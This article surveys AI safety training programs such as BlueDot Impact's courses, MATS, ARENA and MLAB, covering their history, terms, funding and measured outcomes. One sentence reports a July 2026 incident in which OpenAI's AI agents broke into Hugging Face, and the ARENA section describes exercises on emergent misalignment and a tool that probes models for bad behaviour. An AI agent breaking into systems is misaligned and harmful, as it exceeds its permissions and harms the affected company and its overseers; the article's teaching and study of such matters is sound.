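# Training programs and fellowships for entering AI safety research

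## What the programs are and how they grew, 2015 to 2026

AI safety training programs are courses, bootcamps, research projects and fellowships that prepare people to work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Nonprofit organisations run most of them, mostly outside universities, and a few AI companies have also run them since late 2024. Most programs accept people without a doctorate or a published paper. The shortest take a week and are free, and the longest are salaried posts of up to two years. One of the earliest was a three-week summer program in California in 2015. By 2026 BlueDot Impact, which provides online courses, had trained more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page.

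Safety work is research, engineering or policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems more capable, whatever its motive. A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains the most capable AI models.

Researchers dispute where safety work ends and capabilities work begins. Safety work is defined by its purpose and capabilities work by its effect, so a single project can be both. Anthropic's fellowship lists scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard to check directly, as a safety topic, along with adversarial robustness (making models hard to trick) and dangerous capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could help someone do serious harm). But better supervision may also give a company a better product, so a critic could classify the same oversight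 project as capabilities work. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, may also serve both ends, since it could expose deception in a network and show engineers how to build a stronger one. There is no agreed test for such cases, and programs generally call what they teach safety work because of its purpose.

The programs exist because employers want people who have already done research, and beginners struggle to get that first experience. The usual ways in are a doctorate, an internship at a lab or a personal referral (Larkin, 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*). Someone without any of these needs a supervisor, and few people can supervise. The volunteers who organised the first AI Safety Camp in 2018 hoped to ease this shortage, but the senior researchers they asked to advise their teams answered slowly, and the teams had to find their own advisers.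 Programs spread supervision more thinly, so a mentor might see each participant once a week while staff and other participants provide the rest of the help.

### The usual sequence

Advice to newcomers tends to assume a fixed order: an introductory course, a bootcamp, a part-time project, a full-time fellowship and then a job. A bootcamp is a full-time course of a few weeks that focuses on teaching skills through exercises rather than on new research. A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid placement in which a participant does research under a mentor.

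Many people follow some other path. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley is open to applicants with no experience in AI safety, and Anthropic's first fellowship was open to people of any background or career stage. Working machine learning engineers have little need for a bootcamp. Others repeat the same step several times. Fellowships usually tell rejected applicants to apply again and often point them to BlueDot's courses, which some have already finished. People in the field also disagree about which programs belong on which step, particularly in the middle, where a part-time online project and a paid ten-week placement may both count as a "first research experience".

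The table gives typical terms. The figures for BlueDot's courses come from BlueDot Impact, and those for AI Safety Camp come from a notice of its 2025 edition in AI Safety Türkiye's *Newsletter 5*. The rest come from Larkin, who keeps the map on a personal website. Organisers change their terms from round to round, so applicants should check the current ones with them.

| Type | Example | Length | Weekly hours | Pay | Location |
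|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | BlueDot Impact | 5 weeks, or 5 days in the intensive version | About 5, or about 25 in the intensive version | None; free to take | Online |
| Bootcamp | ARENA | 4–5 weeks | Full-time | Travel, visa, housing and meals covered | London |
| Part-time project | AI Safety Camp | 3 months | Part-time | Usually none | Online |
| Full-time fellowship | ERA | 10 weeks | Full-time | Stipend, meals and transport | Cambridge, UK |
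| Full-time fellowship | MATS | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months more | Full-time | $1,250 a week, plus housing or a housing stipend | Berkeley or London |
| Full-time fellowship | LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Full-time | £15,000, plus food and travel support | London |
| Full-time fellowship | Astra | 5 months | Full-time | $8,400 a month | Berkeley |
| Residency | MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Full-time | $155,000–$285,000 a year | Berkeley, London or Washington, at least a third of it in person |

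### The first programs, 2015 to 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of making advanced AI pursue human interests, sponsored its first Summer Fellows Program in July 2015. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills in workshops, ran it. MIRI wanted to hire, but most mathematicians were unfamiliar with the problems it worked on. Public interest had just risen after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a conference on the future of AI, and the organisers thought they could not have planned such a program a year earlier. They planned it in a hurry and advertised it after some people had already made summer plans. They would go ahead only if they found at least 14 good participants. The program was free for those invited.

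The early result was small and is hard to attribute to the program alone. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credits the program, together with six summer workshops, with job offers to two attendees, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant joined in December, one of four hires that took the research team from three people to six. But he had proposed a conjecture at the first of the year's workshops, and MIRI had made him a paid research associate before hiring him full-time, so the three-week program in July may have played only a modest part.

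MIRI and CFAR continued the format. MIRI (2019) announced a fifth annual edition for 9 to 24 August 2019 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, with free food and lodging. Applicants who passed the first screening had one or two Skype interviews. The program was for mathematicians and programmers, and it combined CFAR's rationality teaching with an overview of the field as MIRI saw it and several days of research alongside MIRI's staff. The organisers wanted participants to get better at seeing through their own biases, noticing gaps in arguments, following the main disagreements among AI researchers, and finding a research question and making progress on it. Participants had to stay on site, largely free of other commitments. The program immersed them in MIRI's way of thinking, which suited people who might join MIRI and offered less to those with other interests.

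AI Safety Camp began in November 2017, when Linda Linsefors started asking around at a London conference for people to do safety research with. She and a handful of volunteers rented a hostel in Gran Canaria for ten days in April 2018. Thirty-two people applied, far more than the organisers expected, and 21 of the 25 they accepted could come. Participants proposed the topics themselves, and the camp had no teachers. They formed five teams around the most popular topics and prepared online for about six weeks before working together in person. The event cost €11,572, excluding some items that the organisers paid for themselves.

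The camp was meant to turn interested people into active researchers without using much of any expert's time. Within a month, one team had funding from Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, to continue its project, and at least two participants had changed their career plans towards safety. Many of the others were already junior researchers or had decided to enter the field before they arrived, so the camp had little influence on that choice. Most of the organisers were too exhausted to run another camp, so some of the first participants took over and planned a second one in Prague for that October. The camp has since moved online and now runs for about three months.

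Unlike the camp, the early Oxford fellowships gave each participant their own mentor. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, ran a six-week summer research fellowship in 2018 and an eight-week one in 2019, when it took 11 fellows from about 90 applicants. It then wanted to stop. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, continued the idea in 2020 with 27 fellows from about 300 applicants, meeting online because of the pandemic. Fellows ranged from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, and most met a mentor roughly once a week. Thirteen worked on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that might steer the technology, and only three on technical AI safety. The rest studied biosecurity, policy or broad questions about the long-term future.

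The FHI organisers hoped the fellowship would change what fellows did next, through new contacts and a first try at research. They did not expect its main benefit to come from finished papers. They found 18 mentors for 24 fellows without searching widely, and thought at least ten more people would have agreed if there had been a fellow on the right topic. Mentors for six weeks of light supervision across several subjects were therefore easier to find than the camp's experience suggested. Even so, FHI did not open the fellowship to applicants in 2021, according to FHI's *Summer Research Fellowship*.

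### Courses, bootcamps and MATS, 2021 to 2022

All of these programs assumed that applicants knew the basic arguments about AI risk, but in 2020 there was no structured way to learn them. The standard advice was to read the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their ideas, and to talk to researchers. In Cambridge, England, an AI safety reading group often lost newcomers who could not follow the discussion, while its experienced members kept explaining the same ideas. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student there, offered to write a curriculum on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Ten leaders of local groups tried it between January and March 2021. When the organisers opened it to the public that summer, they expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. They placed 168 participants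 in small groups, each with a facilitator, for seven weekly discussions.

Some people in the field objected that anyone serious could read the original posts, and that a popular course on AGI might inspire more people to build it than to make it safe. The organisers replied that most of their applicants wanted to work on safety, and later added that ChatGPT had made the subject famous anyway. One of the founders conceded that these replies did not satisfy everyone. The course outgrew its student group, and in 2022 the organisers founded BlueDot Impact to run it.

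People who had finished the reading still had no obvious next step, and two programs addressed this in the winter of 2021–22. One was MATS, then short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, which grew directly out of the Cambridge course. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a Stanford University group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, asked the course's facilitators to name promising participants. It interviewed these participants and paid those it chose to work ten hours a week for six weeks, rewriting and extending existing research posts. Evan Hubinger, the only mentor, judged the results in December 2021 and chose who would go on to two months of research on problems from his list.

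The organisers of MATS believed that many people could do alignment research but were kept out by ordinary obstacles, chiefly a lack of mentors, colleagues and money. If so, the remedy was to provide all three in one place. The program's call for applications, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, named the six mentors it had by the summer of 2022. The winter round that followed had at least 17. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had also supported the pilot, recommended $1,008,127 for the summer round, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*.

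The other program taught engineering, because much safety research had come to involve training and testing neural networks, and people who understood the arguments could not always write the code. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Redwood Research, a safety research nonprofit, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs services for the same community, advertised a three-week bootcamp for about 20 people with all expenses paid. Engineers from alignment organisations taught it from 3 to 22 January 2022. When Redwood advertised a second run in *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp*, it said the first had 28 participants. ARENA, in London, now offers a similar bootcamp.

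### The funding shock and the growth that followed

Money was plentiful for most of 2022. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched in February with plans to give away at least $100 million and perhaps $1 billion in its first year, Fortune (2022) reported. FTX collapsed in November. The fund shut down after making about $100 million in grants, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

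The damage spread beyond the fund's own grantees. Open Philanthropy, the other big funder in the field, announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would hold off on evaluating most new applications for longtermist projects, which aim to improve the distant future, while it rethought its plans. It made exceptions for urgent grants, kept its existing commitments, and expected many applicants to wait about a month. The effect on training programs looks more like a delay than a collapse. MATS had closed applications for its winter round weeks before FTX failed, and it continued in the years after. BlueDot reports 400 participants on its first course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. These examples cover only organisations that survived, and they leave out any program that somebody planned in 2022 and never started.

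AI companies began hosting fellowships towards the end of 2024, when Anthropic announced a pilot with applications due by 20 January 2025. It sought 10 to 15 fellows to work with its researchers 40 hours a week for six months. Anthropic said that many able engineers and scientists were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it, and it aimed the pilot mainly at people in the middle of their careers. It had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and the fellowship formalized such work. Each fellow was to produce a paper as first or joint first author. Six months of joint work also shows an employer far more about a person than an interview does, though Anthropic did not give this as a reason.

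By 2026 the established programs had grown large. MATS had supported 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors by the start of the year. BlueDot had moved its headquarters to San Francisco, employed 20 people and had raised $71 million. Newer programs serve narrower groups. The Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists, the M3 fellowship is for senior security professionals, and the Anthropic Residency takes established technical leaders for six weeks to six months. Larkin lists eight closing dates between 7 November and 16 December 2026.

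In 2015, the organisers in California were unsure they could find 14 participants. Since then, the number of applicants has grown faster than the number of places. Larkin cites estimates from May 2026 that the selective full-time programs accept between 3% and 10% of applicants, and the part-time remote ones closer to 20%. The Anthropic fellowship accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, or just over 30 people.

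## Online introductory courses

BlueDot Impact's courses still follow the format that the Cambridge organisers worked out in 2021. In the first course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, everyone did the same readings in the same order. Participants read for about two hours a week and then joined a 90-minute video call in groups of about five, where a facilitator supplied background and kept the discussion on track. The organisers ranked participants by career stage and knowledge of AI safety and machine learning, then grouped people with similar experience. After seven weeks, participants could spend about ten hours on their own project.

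Jamie Bernardi, one of BlueDot's founders, had planned to run the courses alongside his research, but demand grew so fast that they became his main work. When he and his colleagues set up BlueDot in August 2022, a foundation gave them a seed grant.

### A course in 2026

Most people start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour course on where AI is heading and how people might steer it. Staff try to place applicants in groups that fit their schedules. The course takes five days in its intensive version or five weeks part-time, and both versions cover the same material. In each unit, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then discuss the material with about eight others on a two-hour Zoom call. BlueDot treats the two versions as equivalent, though intensive participants have only hours to think about the reading before they discuss it.

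BlueDot Impact divides the course into five units. The first, on the race to build AGI, includes a topic on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next three cover the causes of AI progress, the ways AI could do harm, and strategies for the transition to AGI, including the pace of development. In the last unit, participants choose a problem to focus on and make a plan, which they can condense into one page. Those who finish receive a digital certificate.

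People can then specialise. BlueDot Impact now says its live courses take 25 to 40 hours each. The hours below for governance and biosecurity come from its slightly older course list and may have changed.

| Course | Hours | Intended for | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 | Newcomers, and professionals who want to redirect their skills | None |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 | Researchers, engineers and able people early in their careers | Basic grasp of how language models are trained |
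| Frontier AI Governance | 25 | Policy professionals, and technical people considering policy | AGI Strategy recommended |
| Biosecurity | 30 | Engineers, scientists, policy professionals and entrepreneurs | No biology needed |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 25 | Software engineers and early researchers | Coding experience; priority for Technical AI Safety graduates |

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course surveys the main research areas, including interpretability, scalable oversight and AI control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to). The course does not teach people to do the research. A software engineer who took it wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that it filled many gaps in his knowledge and that the interpretability unit changed what he was working on.

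The project that used to come at the end of the course is now a separate course, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. Participants extend a published paper or improve research code, join an hour-long group check-in each week, and publish the result as a blog post. Past participants have reproduced findings by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and fixed bugs in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability. Most of these projects don't produce new results, but they give beginners practice in research and something to show an employer or a fellowship.

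BlueDot's staff also look for promising people during the technical course and introduce them to hiring managers and fellowship leads. Graduates can apply for up to $20,000 to run a project, or for $20,000 to $200,000 to leave a job and move into the field. BlueDot helps some of them start organisations. The teaching is therefore partly recruitment, and BlueDot describes itself as running a talent pipeline.

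### Live groups and facilitators

Anyone can read the AGI Strategy material online without applying. BlueDot Impact argues that people should still apply because participants get access to its community, grants and personal advice. Participants in the June 2024 alignment course told BlueDot Impact that the group discussions helped them understand the material, meet others and keep up with the reading. One participant in the 2021 course expected to have read most of the material eventually, but thought the course had led them to read some of it months or years sooner.

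Small groups in this format do not survive many absences. Some groups lost all their participants in 2021. In 2024, staff merged or disbanded groups that had shrunk, and some participants had to change their regular meeting time, which annoyed them and their facilitators.

Finding facilitators was the other difficulty. For the early 2022 round, the organisers offered each one an £800 stipend, which they could keep or donate. The organisers still struggled to find enough good ones that year and sent last-minute messages to people they knew. BlueDot then began hiring Teaching Fellows, who each led five to ten groups and worked half-time or more. Candidates had to lead a mock discussion. An earlier notice, AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, listed pay of roughly £27 to £40 an hour. More recently, BlueDot Impact has paid $250 a session, including preparation, or $1,250 for one AGI Strategy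 group.

Paid facilitators made it possible to run far more groups and get better with practice. A safety researcher who volunteers to lead one group may know the research better, but is also more likely to have more urgent work in a given week.

### Who gets a place

BlueDot advertises AGI Strategy to people of any background and says it does not care about their CVs, but in 2026 it reported that it was rejecting more than half of applicants. In 2022 it offered places on its alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants. Staff have debated whether to admit everyone who might benefit or only the strongest applicants, but for years the number of facilitators largely determined how many people they admitted.

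Selecting applicants only helps if staff can tell who will do well. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, compared BlueDot's ratings of applicants with how they did on the course. Facilitators identified 11% of top-rated participants as especially promising, against 5% of the others. But top-rated participants were only slightly more likely to submit a high-quality project (14% against 12%) and no more likely to attend regularly. Jones suspected that the best applicants were keener but also busier, and that some saw no need for a project because their jobs already involved similar work. His comparison covered only people BlueDot had admitted, so the ratings may separate good applicants from poor ones better than these figures suggest.

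Jones also found that 20% of "strong participants" had received a neutral rating, compared with 25% of everyone on the course, and took this as a sign that the ratings had some value. This is weak evidence because his definition of a strong participant included anyone with the top rating, so he would probably have found a gap even if the ratings predicted nothing.

Career stage was more informative. Among doctoral students, 27% produced a high-quality project, compared with 6% of postdoctoral researchers and professors. Professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, undergraduates 5.9 and high school students 4.5. Jones planned to start favouring doctoral students, keep favouring professionals, and test high school students' commitment more carefully. He also looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot should probably have accepted them.

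More open admission can mean that more participants drop out. One smaller online course accepted 82 of its 83 applicants in the summer of 2024. Sixty attended at least one session and 38 finished.

BlueDot has also considered charging participants, partly to find out whether they valued the courses enough to pay. It decided against asking for money upfront, according to its *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*.

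### Enrolment, completion and later jobs

BlueDot Impact's current total of more than 10,000 people includes those who studied biosecurity, as does its older figure of over 7,000, which some descriptions elsewhere still use. In a post about its plans for 2024, BlueDot Impact claimed more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022, but the yearly figures it now publishes for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1,300 people trained.

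Completion rates are harder to establish because BlueDot has measured them in different ways. In 2021, about 120 of 168 participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Staff had no reliable attendance records for 2022. In the June 2024 alignment course, 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project, compared with 36% who submitted one in the March 2024 course and 17% in the February 2023 course. In the June course, 28% of participants submitted a project that BlueDot judged to be high quality.

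One of BlueDot's founders has put the average completion rate at about 75%, compared with as little as 20% on large self-paced online courses. He defined completion as attending all eight discussions and said he was quoting from memory. His figure seems inconsistent with Jones's finding that only about 30% of the March 2024 participants missed no more than one session, though Jones may have included the project weeks. The comparison with self-paced courses also favors BlueDot, since anyone can sign up for those with a click.

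Completion rates don't measure how much a course changed the people who finished it, because those people were probably the most motivated to begin with. In March 2024 the average drop-out rate was 17%, but it was 7% among people who found the course through a search engine and 33% among the few who came through LinkedIn advertisements. People who go looking for a course seem more likely to finish it, however the discussions go. Course length matters too, since BlueDot thought that adding a week in June 2024 had probably lowered attendance. A five-day course could therefore have a higher completion rate than an eight-week one without teaching any better. Some people skipped the project in 2024 because they were already busy with safety work, so a low completion rate was not always a bad result.

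Participants' later jobs are a closer measure of what BlueDot wants to achieve. Its most careful study followed the 342 people it accepted for its 2022 alignment course. Staff judged from application forms that 18 (5%) already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 they searched for each person online and sent a survey, and counted 123 (37%) working on safety roughly full-time.

Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believed that most of them would have been doing something else without the course. This is about 6% of the people accepted, far below the headline 37%, and the figure depends on the judgment of the course's own staff. BlueDot also argues that it helped the 85 find good jobs sooner, which is plausible but difficult to check.

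BlueDot Impact's later figures are larger and vaguer. In 2025, it reported that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained were in "high-impact jobs". By October 2026, it was advertising that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. It does not define either phrase or say whether the 25% excludes people who already had such a role. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, yet BlueDot also says that only "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. Part of the difference may come from people who never graduated or whose "impactful" role has little to do with AI, but the 25% is not a reliable guide to an applicant's chance of getting a safety job.

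### Criticism and revision of the curriculum

Some participants in 2021 found the readings abstract and wanted more about the machine learning of the day. Others finished still confused by central ideas, such as the difference between giving an AI system the right goal and making sure it adopts that goal. Most participants ignored the exercises, which facilitators seldom discussed. Later versions of the course left out a week on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents would reason and act. One reader thought this was reasonable because most beginners would gain little from that week, but considered designing a separate, more advanced course on the conceptual side of alignment.

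BlueDot Impact removed a preliminary week on machine learning because people confused it with the introductory meeting (BlueDot Impact, 2024). It now offers a two-hour self-paced course on the basics instead. In June 2024, participants rated the session on interpretability highest, but it also drew the most complaints, mainly because the readings were hard. Staff considered dropping AI control, which they saw as less relevant to the rest of the course, but it is now one of the main topics of the Technical AI Safety course.

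A more serious objection came from a facilitator who thought the techniques taught in 2024 did not help people address the fundamental problems of alignment. Others said the course was not clear enough about catastrophic risks. BlueDot agreed with the second point and rewrote the session that introduced alignment. In its own review, BlueDot counted it as a failing when participants did not grasp those risks or misunderstood which parts of safety it thought they should work on. The course therefore promotes a position as well as teaching a subject, and may not suit someone looking for a neutral survey, though AGI Strategy does include a topic on objections.

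BlueDot made its largest revision in 2025, after OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024 convinced it that AI was advancing faster than its courses allowed for. Staff interviewed more than 50 experts and planned courses around "defence in depth", the idea that society needs several independent safeguards because any one of them may fail. The plan led to AGI Strategy and a proposed course in defensive engineering, which is not on the current list.

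### University and local groups

Universities and local groups run similar courses on a smaller scale, and BlueDot estimated around the start of 2024 that more than 100 groups worldwide used its curricula. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week course from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants meet weekly in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants, with no set work between meetings. Students spend less time on it than on BlueDot's course, which has three hours of preparation, but they also have less time for reading. Students on the same campus can stay in touch after the course more easily than an online group can. People without a local group sometimes organise their own. Dillan, who has no technical background, invited applications for a reading group on the AGI Strategy material.

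## Engineering bootcamps

Engineering bootcamps teach the coding behind much of the safety research that BlueDot's technical course surveys. Several current bootcamps borrow from Redwood Research's ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which ran for the second time in August 2022.

### MLAB

The ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) took strong programmers who knew about a year of university-level applied maths. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy, according to *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*. About two thirds of the first group were students who could not take a job straight away. Redwood offered about 40 places in the August run, according to *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*.

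Participants spent about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, on pair programming, in which two people work on the same code. They also had daily lectures and reading. Not everyone finished the exercises, and Redwood preferred people to understand the material deeply rather than rush through all of it.

In the first week, participants used PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, to write a program that draws images. They then built ResNet, an image-recognition network, and loaded the weights (the numbers a network learns) from a trained copy. A mistake would probably make their network misclassify pictures, so they found errors quickly. They also wrote a simple version of PyTorch, including backpropagation, the calculation that shows how to change each weight to reduce a network's errors. In the second week they built two language models, BERT and GPT-2.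 The third week covered reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and splitting a model across several processors. An optional fourth week was for projects.

Shlegeris thought people learned faster by building small things than by reading papers or reproducing whole ones, because they got feedback sooner. Some participants were surprised that the curriculum covered so little alignment. He replied that alignment research on real systems took basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general. He also thought that the best curriculum for machine learning jobs elsewhere would not be very different, so the course would have been about as useful to someone who wanted to build more capable AI.

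Redwood Research hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first run of its bootcamp. It has no plans for a third run and gives no reason for stopping, but people can still request the curriculum.

### ARENA's curriculum in 2026

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, combined MLAB's material with a deep learning curriculum by alignment researcher Jacob Hilton. In its first chapter, learners still draw images by ray tracing, build ResNet and write their own backpropagation code. The second round, in 2023, lasted six weeks and included a four-day chapter on training models across many processors. ARENA has since dropped that chapter and added one on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

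ARENA began its ninth round on 5 October 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several safety organisations and fellowships share. It expected about 30 participants and pays no stipend. Each day runs from about ten to six, with a lecture in the morning followed by pair programming. Participants can call a teaching assistant through a chat channel. At the end of the day they fill in a two-minute form, and staff use an algorithm to match people who work well together.

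The first week is an optional review of neural networks, covering PyTorch, image networks, backpropagation and how to choose a model's training settings. All but two people who started the May 2026 round attended.

In the second week, participants build GPT-2 and train a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They then move on to interpretability, where they learn, for example, to train linear probes, simple classifiers that detect whether a network's internal activity contains some piece of information.

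The third week covers reinforcement learning. Participants start with small simulated tasks, then move on to language models. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and a newer method that rewards answers a program can check.

In the fourth week, participants write a multiple-choice test for language models and run it with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also build AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Some go on to study AI control.

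Participants spend the last week on a project, usually reproducing a research paper. They also hear careers talks and can meet former participants who now work in the field.

After the round that ended in February 2026, ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, wrote its largest addition, a chapter called Alignment Science. One set of exercises covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. In another, according to *New ARENA material*, learners build a small version of Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour. The interpretability week now includes parts of this material.

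Participants don't finish the whole ARENA curriculum in the program's four teaching weeks, which have 20 working days. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) lists 33 sets of exercises, 12 of them on transformers and interpretability, and many take at least a day.

### One exercise in outline

In one of the interpretability exercises, participants reproduce a published analysis of how GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to". The model usually continues with "Anna".

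GPT-2 gives every possible next word a score. Participants subtract the score for "Tom" from the score for "Anna" to get *d*, which is positive when the right answer, "Anna", scores higher. They then change the second "Tom" to "Anna", which makes "Tom" the right answer and should turn *d* negative.

Next they run the model on the altered sentence but replace the output of one component with its output on the original sentence. Researchers call this activation patching. If the component matters, *d* should move back towards its original value. Participants measure how far it moves:

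score = (*d* after patching − *d* for the altered sentence) ÷ (*d* for the original sentence − *d* for the altered sentence)

A score of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. If *d* was 3 for the original sentence and −3 for the altered one, a component that brings *d* back to 0 scores 0.5.

Participants repeat this for each of the smallest GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Most score close to 0. Of the few that matter, some detect that a name has appeared twice, some steer the model away from that name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. Participants learn to access a model's internal activity, change one thing at a time and compare the result with a baseline. ARENA suggests using the same method on another behaviour as a final project.

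### Results from four cohorts

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skill from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) before the first day and again on the last day. The table shows the average ratings at the start and end of each round.

| Cohort | Dates | Finished | Applications | Enjoyment | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Safety jobs confirmed by the end |
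|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | Apr–May 2025 | 28 | About 350 | 9.3 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 8, mostly held before the start |
| ARENA 6.0 | Sept–Oct 2025 | 27 | About 280 | 8.9 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4 |
| ARENA 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | 29 | About 370 | 9.7 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | None reported; 4 people in hiring processes |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 26 | 571 | 8.8 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 6, all held before the start |

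Enjoyment depends on more than the teaching. In summer 2026, participants slept in rooms without air conditioning during a series of heatwaves and commuted 40 minutes each way. About ten of the 26 also criticised the morning lectures, most often for going too fast.

Participants' ratings of their own skills are closer to what ARENA wants to know, but they measure confidence. ARENA tests applicants' coding before admitting them, but its reports include no test of their skills at the end. Some participants in autumn 2025 said they had not realised how much they had to learn when they first rated themselves, so the change in their ratings understated what they had learned. In 2026 ARENA asked participants to look back at their first ratings. Most of the summer group thought these had been about right, but a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, which would exaggerate their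 progress.

Ratings for particular tasks are somewhat more informative. In summer 2026, participants' confidence that they could build an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, rose from 2.9 to 7.6.

Participants' enjoyment did not always match their confidence. That cohort's final skill rating was higher for the evaluations week than for any other technical week, but only one person named it as their favourite part. Participants guessed that they could have learned the evaluations material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Each cohort's average guess for the whole course was between nine and eleven weeks. Participants did not test these guesses, and one thought the main benefit of the course was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

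ARENA's job figures are weak evidence of the course's effect, because most of the people with confirmed jobs in the first cohort, and all of them in the last, already had those jobs when they arrived. However, one participant found a part-time safety role through ARENA in autumn 2025, and three people across the two 2026 cohorts said they had entered a hiring process because of their time there.

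Participants also became more confident that AI safety was the right field for them, with ratings rising from 7.4 to 8.7 in the summer of 2026. These ratings measure intention. Eight of the 26 participants already worked in safety or had come from a fellowship. None of the four reports includes any follow-up after the last day.

Other organisers have copied ARENA's measures. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* reports that learning was hard to measure and that the organisers, like ARENA, used self-reported knowledge. Their other targets were a satisfaction rating of 8 out of 10 and a drop-out rate of no more than a third.

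### Shorter bootcamps

ML4Good, short for Machine Learning for Good, lasts about a week and runs in many countries. It teaches beginners in machine learning, whereas ARENA is for people who already have some grounding. ML for Good's *ML4G 2.0* takes MLAB and ARENA as models but includes many more workshops on strategy, governance and the conceptual side of AI safety. Some of its coding exercises come in normal and hard versions, which helps when participants' abilities vary widely. A week leaves little time for practice, so ML4Good seems better suited to someone deciding whether to pursue technical work than to someone who needs the skills for a particular job.

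ARBOx, in Oxford, condenses ARENA's syllabus into two weeks. OAISI, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, runs it for people with a fairly strong technical background who have not worked with transformers or interpretability. In one round, participants spent five days on image networks, transformers and interpretability, two on reinforcement learning and three on a project. The fourth round ran from 28 June to 10 July 2026. Places were free, and participants from outside Oxford got accommodation. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) advertised a separate stream for people interested in non-research work, such as running projects or assessing grants, but the organisers dropped it.

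In a survey of 19 ARBOx participants, 14 were happy with the program's length and the other five wanted it longer. Participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether it had helped them develop technical skills. An organiser who reported these figures warned that ratings given at the end of a program can mislead, and said that a six-month follow-up was under way.

### Hand-coding and AI assistants

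AI systems can now write much of the code that bootcamp participants write by hand. Lovkush Agarwal, who has been a participant and teaching assistant at ARENA, argued in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that its exercises no longer teach the skills researchers most need. The exercises are small, have one correct answer and come with tests to check it. Researchers have to choose an experiment, set up the computing and direct AI coding tools without knowing what the result should be. Agarwal proposed making ARENA's existing material an entry requirement and replacing the course with an optional week on tools and working methods, followed by four one-week research projects.

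Another former participant, who had since completed the MATS fellowship, mostly agreed. He thought a week would be enough to cover the most valuable material and that solving the exercises had not made him a much better researcher. He placed more value on the confidence he gained and the people he met.

The exercise on Anna and Tom illustrates Agarwal's point. An AI assistant could write the patching code in moments. A researcher would still have to decide which sentence to alter and what to measure, but the exercise makes both choices for the participants. However, a mistake in the code can produce plausible scores, and someone who has never written patching code may not notice.

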